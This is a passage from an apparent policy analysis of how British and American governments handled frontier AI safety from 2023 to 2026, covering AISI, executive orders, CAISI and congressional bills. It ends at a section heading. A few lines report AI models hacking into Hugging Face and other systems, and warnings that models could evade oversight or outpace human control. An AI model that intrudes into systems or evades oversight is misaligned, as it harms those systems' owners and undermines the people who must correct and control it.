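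The campaign group ControlAI offered individual politicians private briefings on the risk of human extinction from AI and asked them to sign a public statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025, more than 100 politicians from all the main parties had signed, including Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister.

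This made it harder for ministers to treat extinction as a fringe worry. Still, 100 signatories would have been only about 7% of the members of the two houses, even if all of them had sat at Westminster. Signing also carries little risk for a politician, and peers never face voters. The campaign did not get a bill into the 2026 King's Speech. Its more lasting effect may have been to give members of different parties a shared position before the subject became prominent, so that none of them had to adopt an opponent's position.

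Some Labour supporters wanted much more than the party's manifesto had promised. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged Britain to lead negotiations for an international ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It cited AISI as one reason Britain should lead.

AISI was an unusual champion because its staff are civil servants and cannot campaign against their own ministers. They could still test models and report the results. In spring 2026 AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any it had tested, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and a Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, warned British businesses in *AI cyber threats* (2026)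 that new models could do work that had previously required rare criminal expertise.

Mythos was a capability shock, and the government noticed quickly because it had people who could measure it. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that AISI was the only body outside the United States with early access to the Mythos models. Kendall and Jarvis asked businesses to improve their defences, but ministers imposed no new duty on the companies building the models. AISI had warned ministers, but no politician with enough power had yet decided to turn the warning into a rule.

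### Four months of hesitation

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister on 20 July 2026. He had promised regional investment and the biggest changes in forty years, and AI safety was not central to either. In September he said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain took the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

Pressure on Burnham increased that month when Ed Davey, leader of the Liberal Democrats, Britain's third party, asked him in the Commons about reports that Anthropic had withheld a model from AISI. Such questions had been missing during the retreat. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security".

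On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI bill and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its Labour chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country had laws fit for the purpose. The committee's main concerns were much broader than frontier AI and included discrimination, privacy and redress. Judging by the American state laws, a bill that broad could be harder to pass than one limited to testing.

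Ministers would not commit to a particular policy. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, wrote on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later Narayan complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026). Breese (2026) described a government that wanted to lead on AI rules but could not agree on how far they should go or which risks to cover.

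Narayan's letter was addressed to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee admired AISI's work but had trouble getting to speak to it. Byrne had first requested a meeting in July, and had written to AISI on 7 September to press for it. On 13 October the committee finally questioned AISI, after hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind had to respond to the former employees the same day, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

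The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. The report listed gaps in British law, such as the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, and recommended a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. Burnham had these detailed proposals from members of three parties twelve days before he changed the government's position.

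### The statement of 30 November

On Sunday 29 November AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. According to Self's *Burnham* (2026), they said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

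Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees, and published the whole letter that afternoon. He proposed four principles:

| Principle | What Burnham asked for |
|---|---|
| **Control** | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in |
| **Transparency** | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly |
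| **Independent checks** | Outside experts can examine how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies |
| **AI for good** | Developers build AI for uses such as medicine and keep it away from bad actors |

He hopes the G20 will adopt them as a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also lists several domestic measures. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and the latest Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this would go to AISI.

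In the exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credited Sunak with establishing AISI, which he called "a global asset". Byrne told him the principles echoed the committee's report, and three of them do correspond fairly closely to gaps the committee had identified. But the committee wanted powers, such as a legal right of access to models, while Burnham offered principles for other countries to discuss. The only bill he promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, sets rules mainly for essential services, data centres and IT providers.

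### What changed Burnham's position

Burnham told the committee that his statement came from conversations with AISI, the AI companies and other leaders. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday. He said some people in the companies had become worried enough to think that governments should intervene.

It seems likely that AISI had already been persuading Downing Street in private, and that its letter let Burnham show the public why he was acting. The letter probably did not trigger his announcement by itself, because it arrived only one day earlier and the announcement included four principles, a named international agreement and a new cabinet committee. Burnham also said he had taken considerable advice before speaking.

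A cyberattack had also hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, the week before. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though the investigation was not finished. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, although some of that increase could come from organisations looking harder for AI. The attack made the danger much easier to explain, but it cannot have started the change, because Burnham had promised to put AI first at the G20 in September.

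Company executives played a large part in both the start of Britain's work on AI safety and its return to it. Amodei and Hassabis had also attended Sunak's meeting in 2023, as had Sam Altman of OpenAI, to whom Burnham planned to speak next. The executives may be sincerely alarmed, but they also have opinions about which rules would suit their companies. AISI gives a prime minister some way to check their claims, at least about the models it can test.

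### Where the parties stood in December 2026

The main disagreement about legislation was within the governing party. Labour's leadership supported international principles and more testing but set no date for a frontier AI bill. Sobel and Byrne, both Labour committee chairs, wanted laws.

The Liberal Democrats had favoured regulation since their 2024 manifesto, and Davey had pressed Burnham about access to models. The Greens had wanted a cautious approach to AI in 2024, with particular attention to its effects on working life. The Conservatives' position is less clear. They were proud of having created AISI, and Conservative MPs sat on both committees that reported in the autumn, but in office the party had preferred to wait before legislating.

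Reform UK's position is the hardest to determine. It had no member on either committee, so it was not part of the cross-party support for new laws that autumn. On 4 December PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) treated the parties' disagreements as still taking shape. Reform competes with the Conservatives for right-wing voters. If it attacked AI rules as a burden on business, or Burnham's compact as foreign interference, the Conservatives would have to choose between defending Sunak's record and appealing to Reform's voters. They faced a similar choice over climate policy in 2025.

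British voters would give such an attack little support at first. In a survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes in late 2024, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. About 88% thought it important that government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product. NatCen, a social research organisation, notes that studies of particular uses of AI have found only a small link between political attitudes and views on regulation. But these surveys were done before any large British party had campaigned against AI rules, so they cannot show how firmly people hold their views.

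### How well the policy recovered

| Measure | Britain, December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and expertise** | AISI kept testing the strongest models and advised the prime minister directly | Strong |
| **Legal basis** | AISI still rests on ministers' decisions | Weak |
| **Access to models** | Early access to Mythos in spring, then a 17-day interruption in September | Good but insecure |
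| **Time from shock to action** | More than seven months after the April warning, no new duty on frontier developers | Slow |
| **Changes of government** | AISI survived a change of party and a change of prime minister | Strong for AISI, unknown for the principles |

The time to action depends on which shock it is measured from. Burnham responded to the letter of 29 November within a day, but officials already knew in April that Mythos was a large advance in cyberattack capability, and speeches and reviews do not count as action. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a real obligation by requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but developing a frontier model would not by itself make a company subject to it.

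The Manchester summit is not until November 2027. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests that Burnham's timetable could change sharply, judging by his first four months. If AI companies are close to systems that improve themselves, a year is a long time to spend agreeing on principles. But most frontier developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction, so there is a case for starting with other governments. In the meantime, Parliament could still give AISI a legal basis without anyone else's agreement.

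### Why Britain came back

Britain's return was easier because both parties had backed AISI. Labour had been funding it for two years, so Burnham could praise it without conceding anything to the Conservatives, who could hardly call it a Labour project when Sunak had created it. A peer in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it as Sunak's creation with Labour's support. De Zoete, the director who wrote to Burnham, had earlier been Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. This history is consistent with the earlier finding that party turnover made no difference to the survival of British public bodies.

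Sunak's later role as a senior adviser to Anthropic complicates this shared ownership. The official *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* calls him the driving force behind the 2023 summit. A politician could use that link to portray AISI as friendly to the companies, though in December 2026 this was only a possible line of attack.

The security label may have helped too. Kyle took bias and free speech away from AISI, and those subjects have divided parties in American state legislatures. But Burnham's main concern on 30 November was AI that improves itself beyond human control, which fits the label less well. AISI could advise him on that because its staff had kept working on it, and they had done so more because of Kyle's instructions and AISI's own choices than because of its name.

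Neither of these explains why the change came in November 2026, so something more recent must account for the timing. Both parties had backed AISI since 2024, and its name had included "Security" since February 2025, yet ministers spent most of that time postponing the bill.

One possible explanation is Burnham himself. As a new prime minister, he did not have to defend Starmer's delays and could make AI his own subject. But in September and October his ministers were still undecided and worrying about doomerism, so a change of leader was not enough. Starmer had not lacked expert advice either. His AI adviser, Jade Leung, was also AISI's chief technology officer, and she told The Star in May that she lay awake over how fast the technology moved compared with governments.

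AI progress fits the timing better. By November, AISI believed that AI was speeding up AI development, and the number of AI-assisted attacks had jumped. American policy was also moving that autumn, which suggests a common cause. Yet Mythos had been a big jump in April, and ministers had responded with a letter to businesses. Perhaps the November evidence was more frightening. Or perhaps it took several warnings, along with a committee report and an approaching G20 presidency, before a prime minister saw more to gain from acting than from waiting.

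Most plausibly, AI progress and Burnham's arrival determined when Britain returned to the subject, while shared ownership and AISI's surviving expertise made the return easier. The evidence from one country is not enough to establish how much each mattered. In particular, nobody knows what Burnham would have done if AISI had lost its testers in 2025. He might have heard the same warnings from Amodei and Hassabis but had no public body able to advise him on whether to believe them.

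### Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia followed Britain's retreat but not its return. Canada's Liberal government introduced an AI bill in 2022, which lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Mark Carney then replaced Justin Trudeau as Liberal leader and prime minister. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the Trudeau government had opened in November 2024, continued its work and helped fund AISI's Alignment Project.

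In September 2024 Australia's Labor government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. After its re-election in 2025 a different minister took over, and in December the government published a national plan that dropped the guardrails and relied on existing laws instead. A week earlier it had announced its own AI safety institute, a testing body with about A$30 million in funding.

Until the end of 2025, all three governments found it easier to pay for a safety institute than to regulate AI companies. Canada's case also suggests that a new leader alone does not explain Britain's return. Carney, like Burnham, replaced a prime minister of his own party mid-parliament, but his government moved away from AI regulation. A new leader makes it easier to change policy in either direction.

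## The United States, 2023 to 2026

Carney and Burnham each took over from a prime minister of their own party. The US presidency changed parties in January 2025, and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on the day he took office. Less than 17 months later, Trump signed an order inviting companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Polarization explains the revocation fairly well, but it explains much less of Trump's later return to government scrutiny of AI models.

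### Biden's order and its repeal

Biden signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it with a signature. The order's main provision on frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over industry for national defence. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the government and share its safety test results. Probably no model in 2023 had been trained with that much computation, so Biden's officials were preparing for the next generation.

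Much of the order dealt with other subjects, including discrimination in housing, workers' rights, privacy and visas for skilled immigrants. In the study by Jacobson and colleagues, the bills that divided state legislators were those that tied AI to race or to burdens on business, and Biden's order tied AI to both. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

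Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. This ended the testing and reporting requirements and signalled a lighter approach to regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The requirements had lasted less than 15 months. The revocation is the clearest American example of polarization, since a party campaigned against a safety rule, won, and removed it within hours of taking office. The filibuster, which has protected much of the Dodd-Frank Act, could not protect the rule because the Senate had never voted on it.

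### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release.

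The institute stayed open after Trump's repeal. Its first director left in February 2025, and in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The centre's new mission included protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules and looking for security flaws in foreign models. In September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable than American ones and easier to hijack.

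In the terms used earlier, this was a partial conversion. CAISI took on the task of helping American companies compete, but it kept its agreements with developers and was still supposed to test for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The administration's July 2025 AI plan gave it a leading role in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

By Lewis's figures, the centre was in danger of being closed because it was new, it had no statute, and the president came from a different party than its founder. It may have survived because its testing was useful against China and the companies valued having one office to deal with. Closing it would also have saved almost no money.

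### The states keep their power to legislate

In May 2025 the House voted 215–214 to pass a large tax and spending bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters of overriding state laws in this way argue that companies cannot comply with fifty sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the provision.

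The senators agreed less than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Many of its critics were worried about children or about musicians whose voices AI can imitate, and few were worried about pathogens. Even so, the moratorium would probably have blocked the state laws on frontier AI that followed.

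In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it after other Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects whistleblowers.

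New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. Illinois has since passed a frontier safety law too. Democrats govern all three states.

Trump responded to state regulation with another executive order in December 2025. Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* describes the June 2026 order as building on it. The December order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since a president cannot cancel them alone. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Because xAI had started the case, the government did not choose it entirely freely. But joining it carried little risk of dividing Republicans, since the parties already disagree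 about algorithmic discrimination.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reports that Mythos partly inspired the White House to draft an order on AI safety. A legal commentary on Mondaq also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Both models could find serious flaws in software and exploit them without human help, which made it much harder for officials to leave frontier AI to the companies.

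The White House had invited AI executives to watch Trump sign the draft on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on the country's lead over China.

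Twelve days later, on 2 June, he signed a reduced version in private, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft had let the government examine models for up to 90 days, which the final order cut to 30. BGR considered the result a workable starting point.

The text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes up three pages of the official journal. It sets out a process in four steps:

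1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

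The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

The order is much narrower than Biden's. Its tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also highly capable at hacking. The order also does not mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, is only one of several officials the lead agencies must consult. The Trump administration had returned to pre-release testing, but it gave the leading role to an intelligence agency instead of the public body that had done this testing since 2024.

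The order drew criticism from opposite directions. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called voluntary cooperation a fiction and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other parts of AI development, including content.

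### How voluntary the reviews were

Some evidence soon supported Thierer's view. In June the government placed two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It then worked with Anthropic to make the models more secure before they became available again. The legal blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out that the order's ban on compulsory licences does not cover export controls, and that any model the NSA designated would be a strong candidate for such controls.

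A company that refuses a voluntary review therefore takes a considerable risk. OpenAI worked closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said that month that it had given the government a cybersecurity model before release. The companies may have wanted the government's help anyway, but it is hard to tell after what happened to Anthropic.

The detailed framework for these reviews was due by 1 August. The White House said it had met the deadline but refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" it.

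In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own. On 4 August staff from both companies, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and smaller firms met officials in Washington to go through a draft. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

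Keeping test questions secret is easy to justify, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass, but there is less reason to hide how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result. The arrangement closely resembles Culpepper's quiet politics, in which officials and companies settle the terms between themselves, although public attention to AI was high at the time. It also makes policy drift almost impossible to detect. If the government and the companies agreed to drop half the tests, opposition politicians would not know and so could not object.

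### A testing centre without a director

While the White House was building this process, CAISI was losing its leaders. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that nobody had given a reason. The head of NIST then also ran the centre. In August members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing test results, and OpenAI urged policymakers to give it more money and support. CAISI's $10 million budget was about an eighth of the British institute's.

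The White House had been gaining influence over the centre for months. Around April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to manage it jointly with him, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross.

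The three senior officials may have more influence working for the president's staff than they had at the Commerce Department. But the centre is small and can hardly spare them, and their new work is harder for Congress and the public to see. Britain's AISI also advises the prime minister closely, but it has kept its director and its testers.

The latest name change mattered much less. On 29 September Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name in under three years.

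### What Trump said in the autumn

Trump's statements about AI risk changed quickly that autumn. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". By the end of the month he was asking companies for "tremendous self-policing", and six developers had joined an Accord on Super Intelligence with the White House.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump had met the leaders of the largest AI companies days earlier (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force is supposed to put the accord into practice, and Clayton may let the industry set up its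 own organisation to write safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

In early November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

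From the cancelled ceremony in May to the speech in November, Trump consistently opposed strict rules and put the race with China first. He changed his mind much more about whether AI's dangers were a problem to manage.

Trump went from "hoax" to a task force under the head of national intelligence in three weeks, and his party did not split over it. This somewhat weakens the earlier argument that a party that has called a danger invented will find it very hard to change position. Many Republican voters had no firm view of his AI policy in September, so he had little to contradict. However, he had not asked Republicans to accept a binding law on frontier models, which would be a harder test of whether they would follow him.

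### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Two days after Trump signed the June order, six members of the House released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort, each joined by two colleagues from their own party.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The framework would also have to cover models a company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would also require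 audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

In exchange, the bill would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with national standards that state attorneys general could enforce.

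Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and unions. Some of the strongest criticism came from AI safety groups. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" because it would make the federal standard a maximum for state laws rather than a minimum. His group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states.

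The recent history of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supports their caution. A federal rule has little effect while the officials in charge decline to enforce it, and the draft would have barred states from filling the gap with new laws on AI development for three years, a long time in AI. But the ban would have been temporary, and state attorneys general would have kept a power of enforcement that no president could remove by firing federal staff. Companies in every state would also have faced audits that most states do not require. The value of the exchange depends mostly on how strict those audits would have been.

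### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five cosponsors, including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It was a stand-alone bill taken from the larger draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require documentation for each model, risk management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with stricter duties for larger developers. Franklin said it would cover only the few companies that invest heavily in AI research and development (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, so the bill probably did not end the dispute over pre-emption.

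The measures so far differ a good deal in whom they cover and how much force they have.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biden's order, 2023** | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Tell the government and share safety test results | Binding until January 2025 |
| **California's law, 2025** | Developers of models of that size, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Binding in California |
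| **Trump's order, 2026** | Developers of models that the NSA finds highly capable at cyberattacks | Offer up to 30 days of early access | Voluntary |
| **Obernolte-Trahan draft, 2026** | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and undergo audits | Draft |
| **FRONTIER Act, 2026** | Developers with large research budgets | Undergo audits and report serious incidents | Bill before Congress |

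House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act.

The Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, although AI was rarely a leading issue in the campaign. They will control both chambers of Congress from January, as Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new majority may want stronger duties and less pre-emption of state laws. But Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and the Senate still has its filibuster, so a law on frontier AI will need Republican support.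 Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the patchwork of state laws.

### Splits inside the parties

Several of the most important decisions of these years came from disputes within a party. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks stopped the May draft, which others around the same president had written. Blackburn and the Republican governors defeated a moratorium that most House Republicans had just voted for. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further than most Democrats when he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test the most advanced models before developers could deploy them.

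Democrats disagreed about how much regulation the industry could bear and who should regulate it. Newsom vetoed a bill that his party's legislators had passed, and Trahan negotiated away state powers that many of her colleagues wanted to keep.

Campaign money followed the same lines. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, was running in a Democratic primary. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and Carson set up a rival network with separate funds for each party's candidates.

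These splits can make a lost policy easier or harder to recover. Supporters of safety policy inside the governing party can revive it without waiting for an election, as they did with the order in 2026, within two weeks of its cancellation. But they had to give up 60 of the 90 days, because their opponents could also phone the president. A bipartisan bill can also fail when neither party opposes it, if enough members of each dislike different parts of it.

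### What brought policy back

Democrats in Congress can claim little credit for the June order. They controlled neither chamber and could not force the administration to answer questions. The order dealt with none of their main concerns, such as discrimination and jobs, and Sanders thought it nearly useless.

The release of Mythos explains the timing much better. The White House had shown no interest in such an order before Anthropic announced the model, and it had a draft ready about six weeks later. British ministers learned about the model in the same month, from a better-staffed testing institute, and responded with a letter to businesses. The responses differed because of the governments' legal powers, not party politics. The American government had legal power over the company, including export controls, while Britain had to rely on the company's goodwill.

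Security officials probably determined the form of the return. Once the danger was hacking, the NSA and the national cyber director had a clear reason to be involved and the standing to argue with the president's friends in the technology industry. The focus on security made the policy acceptable to an administration that had mocked safety, but also explains why the order leaves out pathogens and loss of control.

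The opposition made its larger contribution in the states. The $500 million threshold in the Obernolte-Trahan draft and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follow the California law that Democrats passed in 2025. State laws also gave companies a reason to want a federal one. In Kingdon's terms, the states had a proposal ready when Congress became interested. The FRONTIER Act probably would not exist if no Democrat had mentioned AI safety since 2024, though the June order might look much the same.

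Electoral competition may instead have been a cause of the steps taken in the autumn, even if no particular Democratic proposal was. In September, as the midterms approached, large majorities of voters wanted stricter guardrails, and the hacking incidents had been in the news for weeks. Trump may have created his task force because his party was about to lose an election. But growing alarm among intelligence officials would explain the timing equally well, and it is unclear from the public statements which mattered more.

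### How well the policy recovered

| Measure | United States, December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff and expertise** | CAISSI lacks a permanent director and was due to lose three senior officials to the White House; the NSA can test for hacking | Weak, except on cyberattacks |
| **Legal basis** | CAISSI and the June order both rest on executive decisions; three states have frontier laws | Weak federally, stronger in the states |
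| **Access to models** | Leading developers provided models before release in the summer, with export controls in the background | Good but informal |
| **Time from shock to action** | About two months from the Mythos announcement to export controls on two models | Fast, but for one company |
| **Changes of government** | The testing centre outlived Biden's presidency; his reporting rule did not | Mixed |

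The speed depends on which measure counts as the response. The June order does not count, because it asks for voluntary cooperation. The export controls do, since Anthropic had to keep two models off the market, but they applied to particular products and did not create a general rule. The Super Intelligence Force's October requirement to report security incidents is broader, if the government enforces it.

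The United States acted faster and more forcefully than Britain while its testing body grew weaker. A government can evidently restrict a dangerous model without a strong testing body, at least when its intelligence agencies already understand the danger. Such a government would be in a worse position if the next shock involved biology.

### Whether this was polarization

The American case fits the label of partisan polarization only in part.

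| Decision | Party pattern |
|---|---|
| **Repeal of Biden's order, January 2025** | Republicans against a Democratic policy |
| **Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025** | 99–1 |
| **State frontier laws, 2025–2026** | Passed in states that Democrats govern |
| **The June order, May–June 2026** | A dispute among Trump's officials and allies |
| **House committee vote on the testing centre, June 2026** | Unanimous |
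| **FRONTIER Act, July 2026** | Sponsors from both parties |

Biden's and Trump's orders show that they were far apart on regulation in general, but they never differed much on whether the government should test frontier models before release. Biden's institute tested them, Trump's officials kept the agreements, and by 2026 Trump himself had asked for testing. Members of Congress disagreed more about whether states should regulate AI than about whether anybody should. The states, several Republican senators and many Democrats kept pressing for rules throughout, so this was not a retreat by consensus. The period is best described as one of a polarized presidency and a Congress whose divisions mostly cut across the parties.

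That could change in 2027. Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the unpublished framework and ask why CAISI stopped reporting its results. They might uncover much that the public ought to know. But they will also be investigating a Republican president in the run-up to an election, and Republicans who supported model testing when Obernolte proposed it may be less willing to support it once it is tied to Democratic subpoenas.

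## Should AI safety be kept out of party politics?

Advocates of safety policy are divided over the same choice that faces Democratic committee chairs in 2027, between public investigations and private negotiation. Some believe that public attention leads to party fights and bad laws, so they want to settle the rules quietly. Others believe that without public attention nothing will pass and the AI companies will get the outcome they want.

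### The argument for keeping quiet

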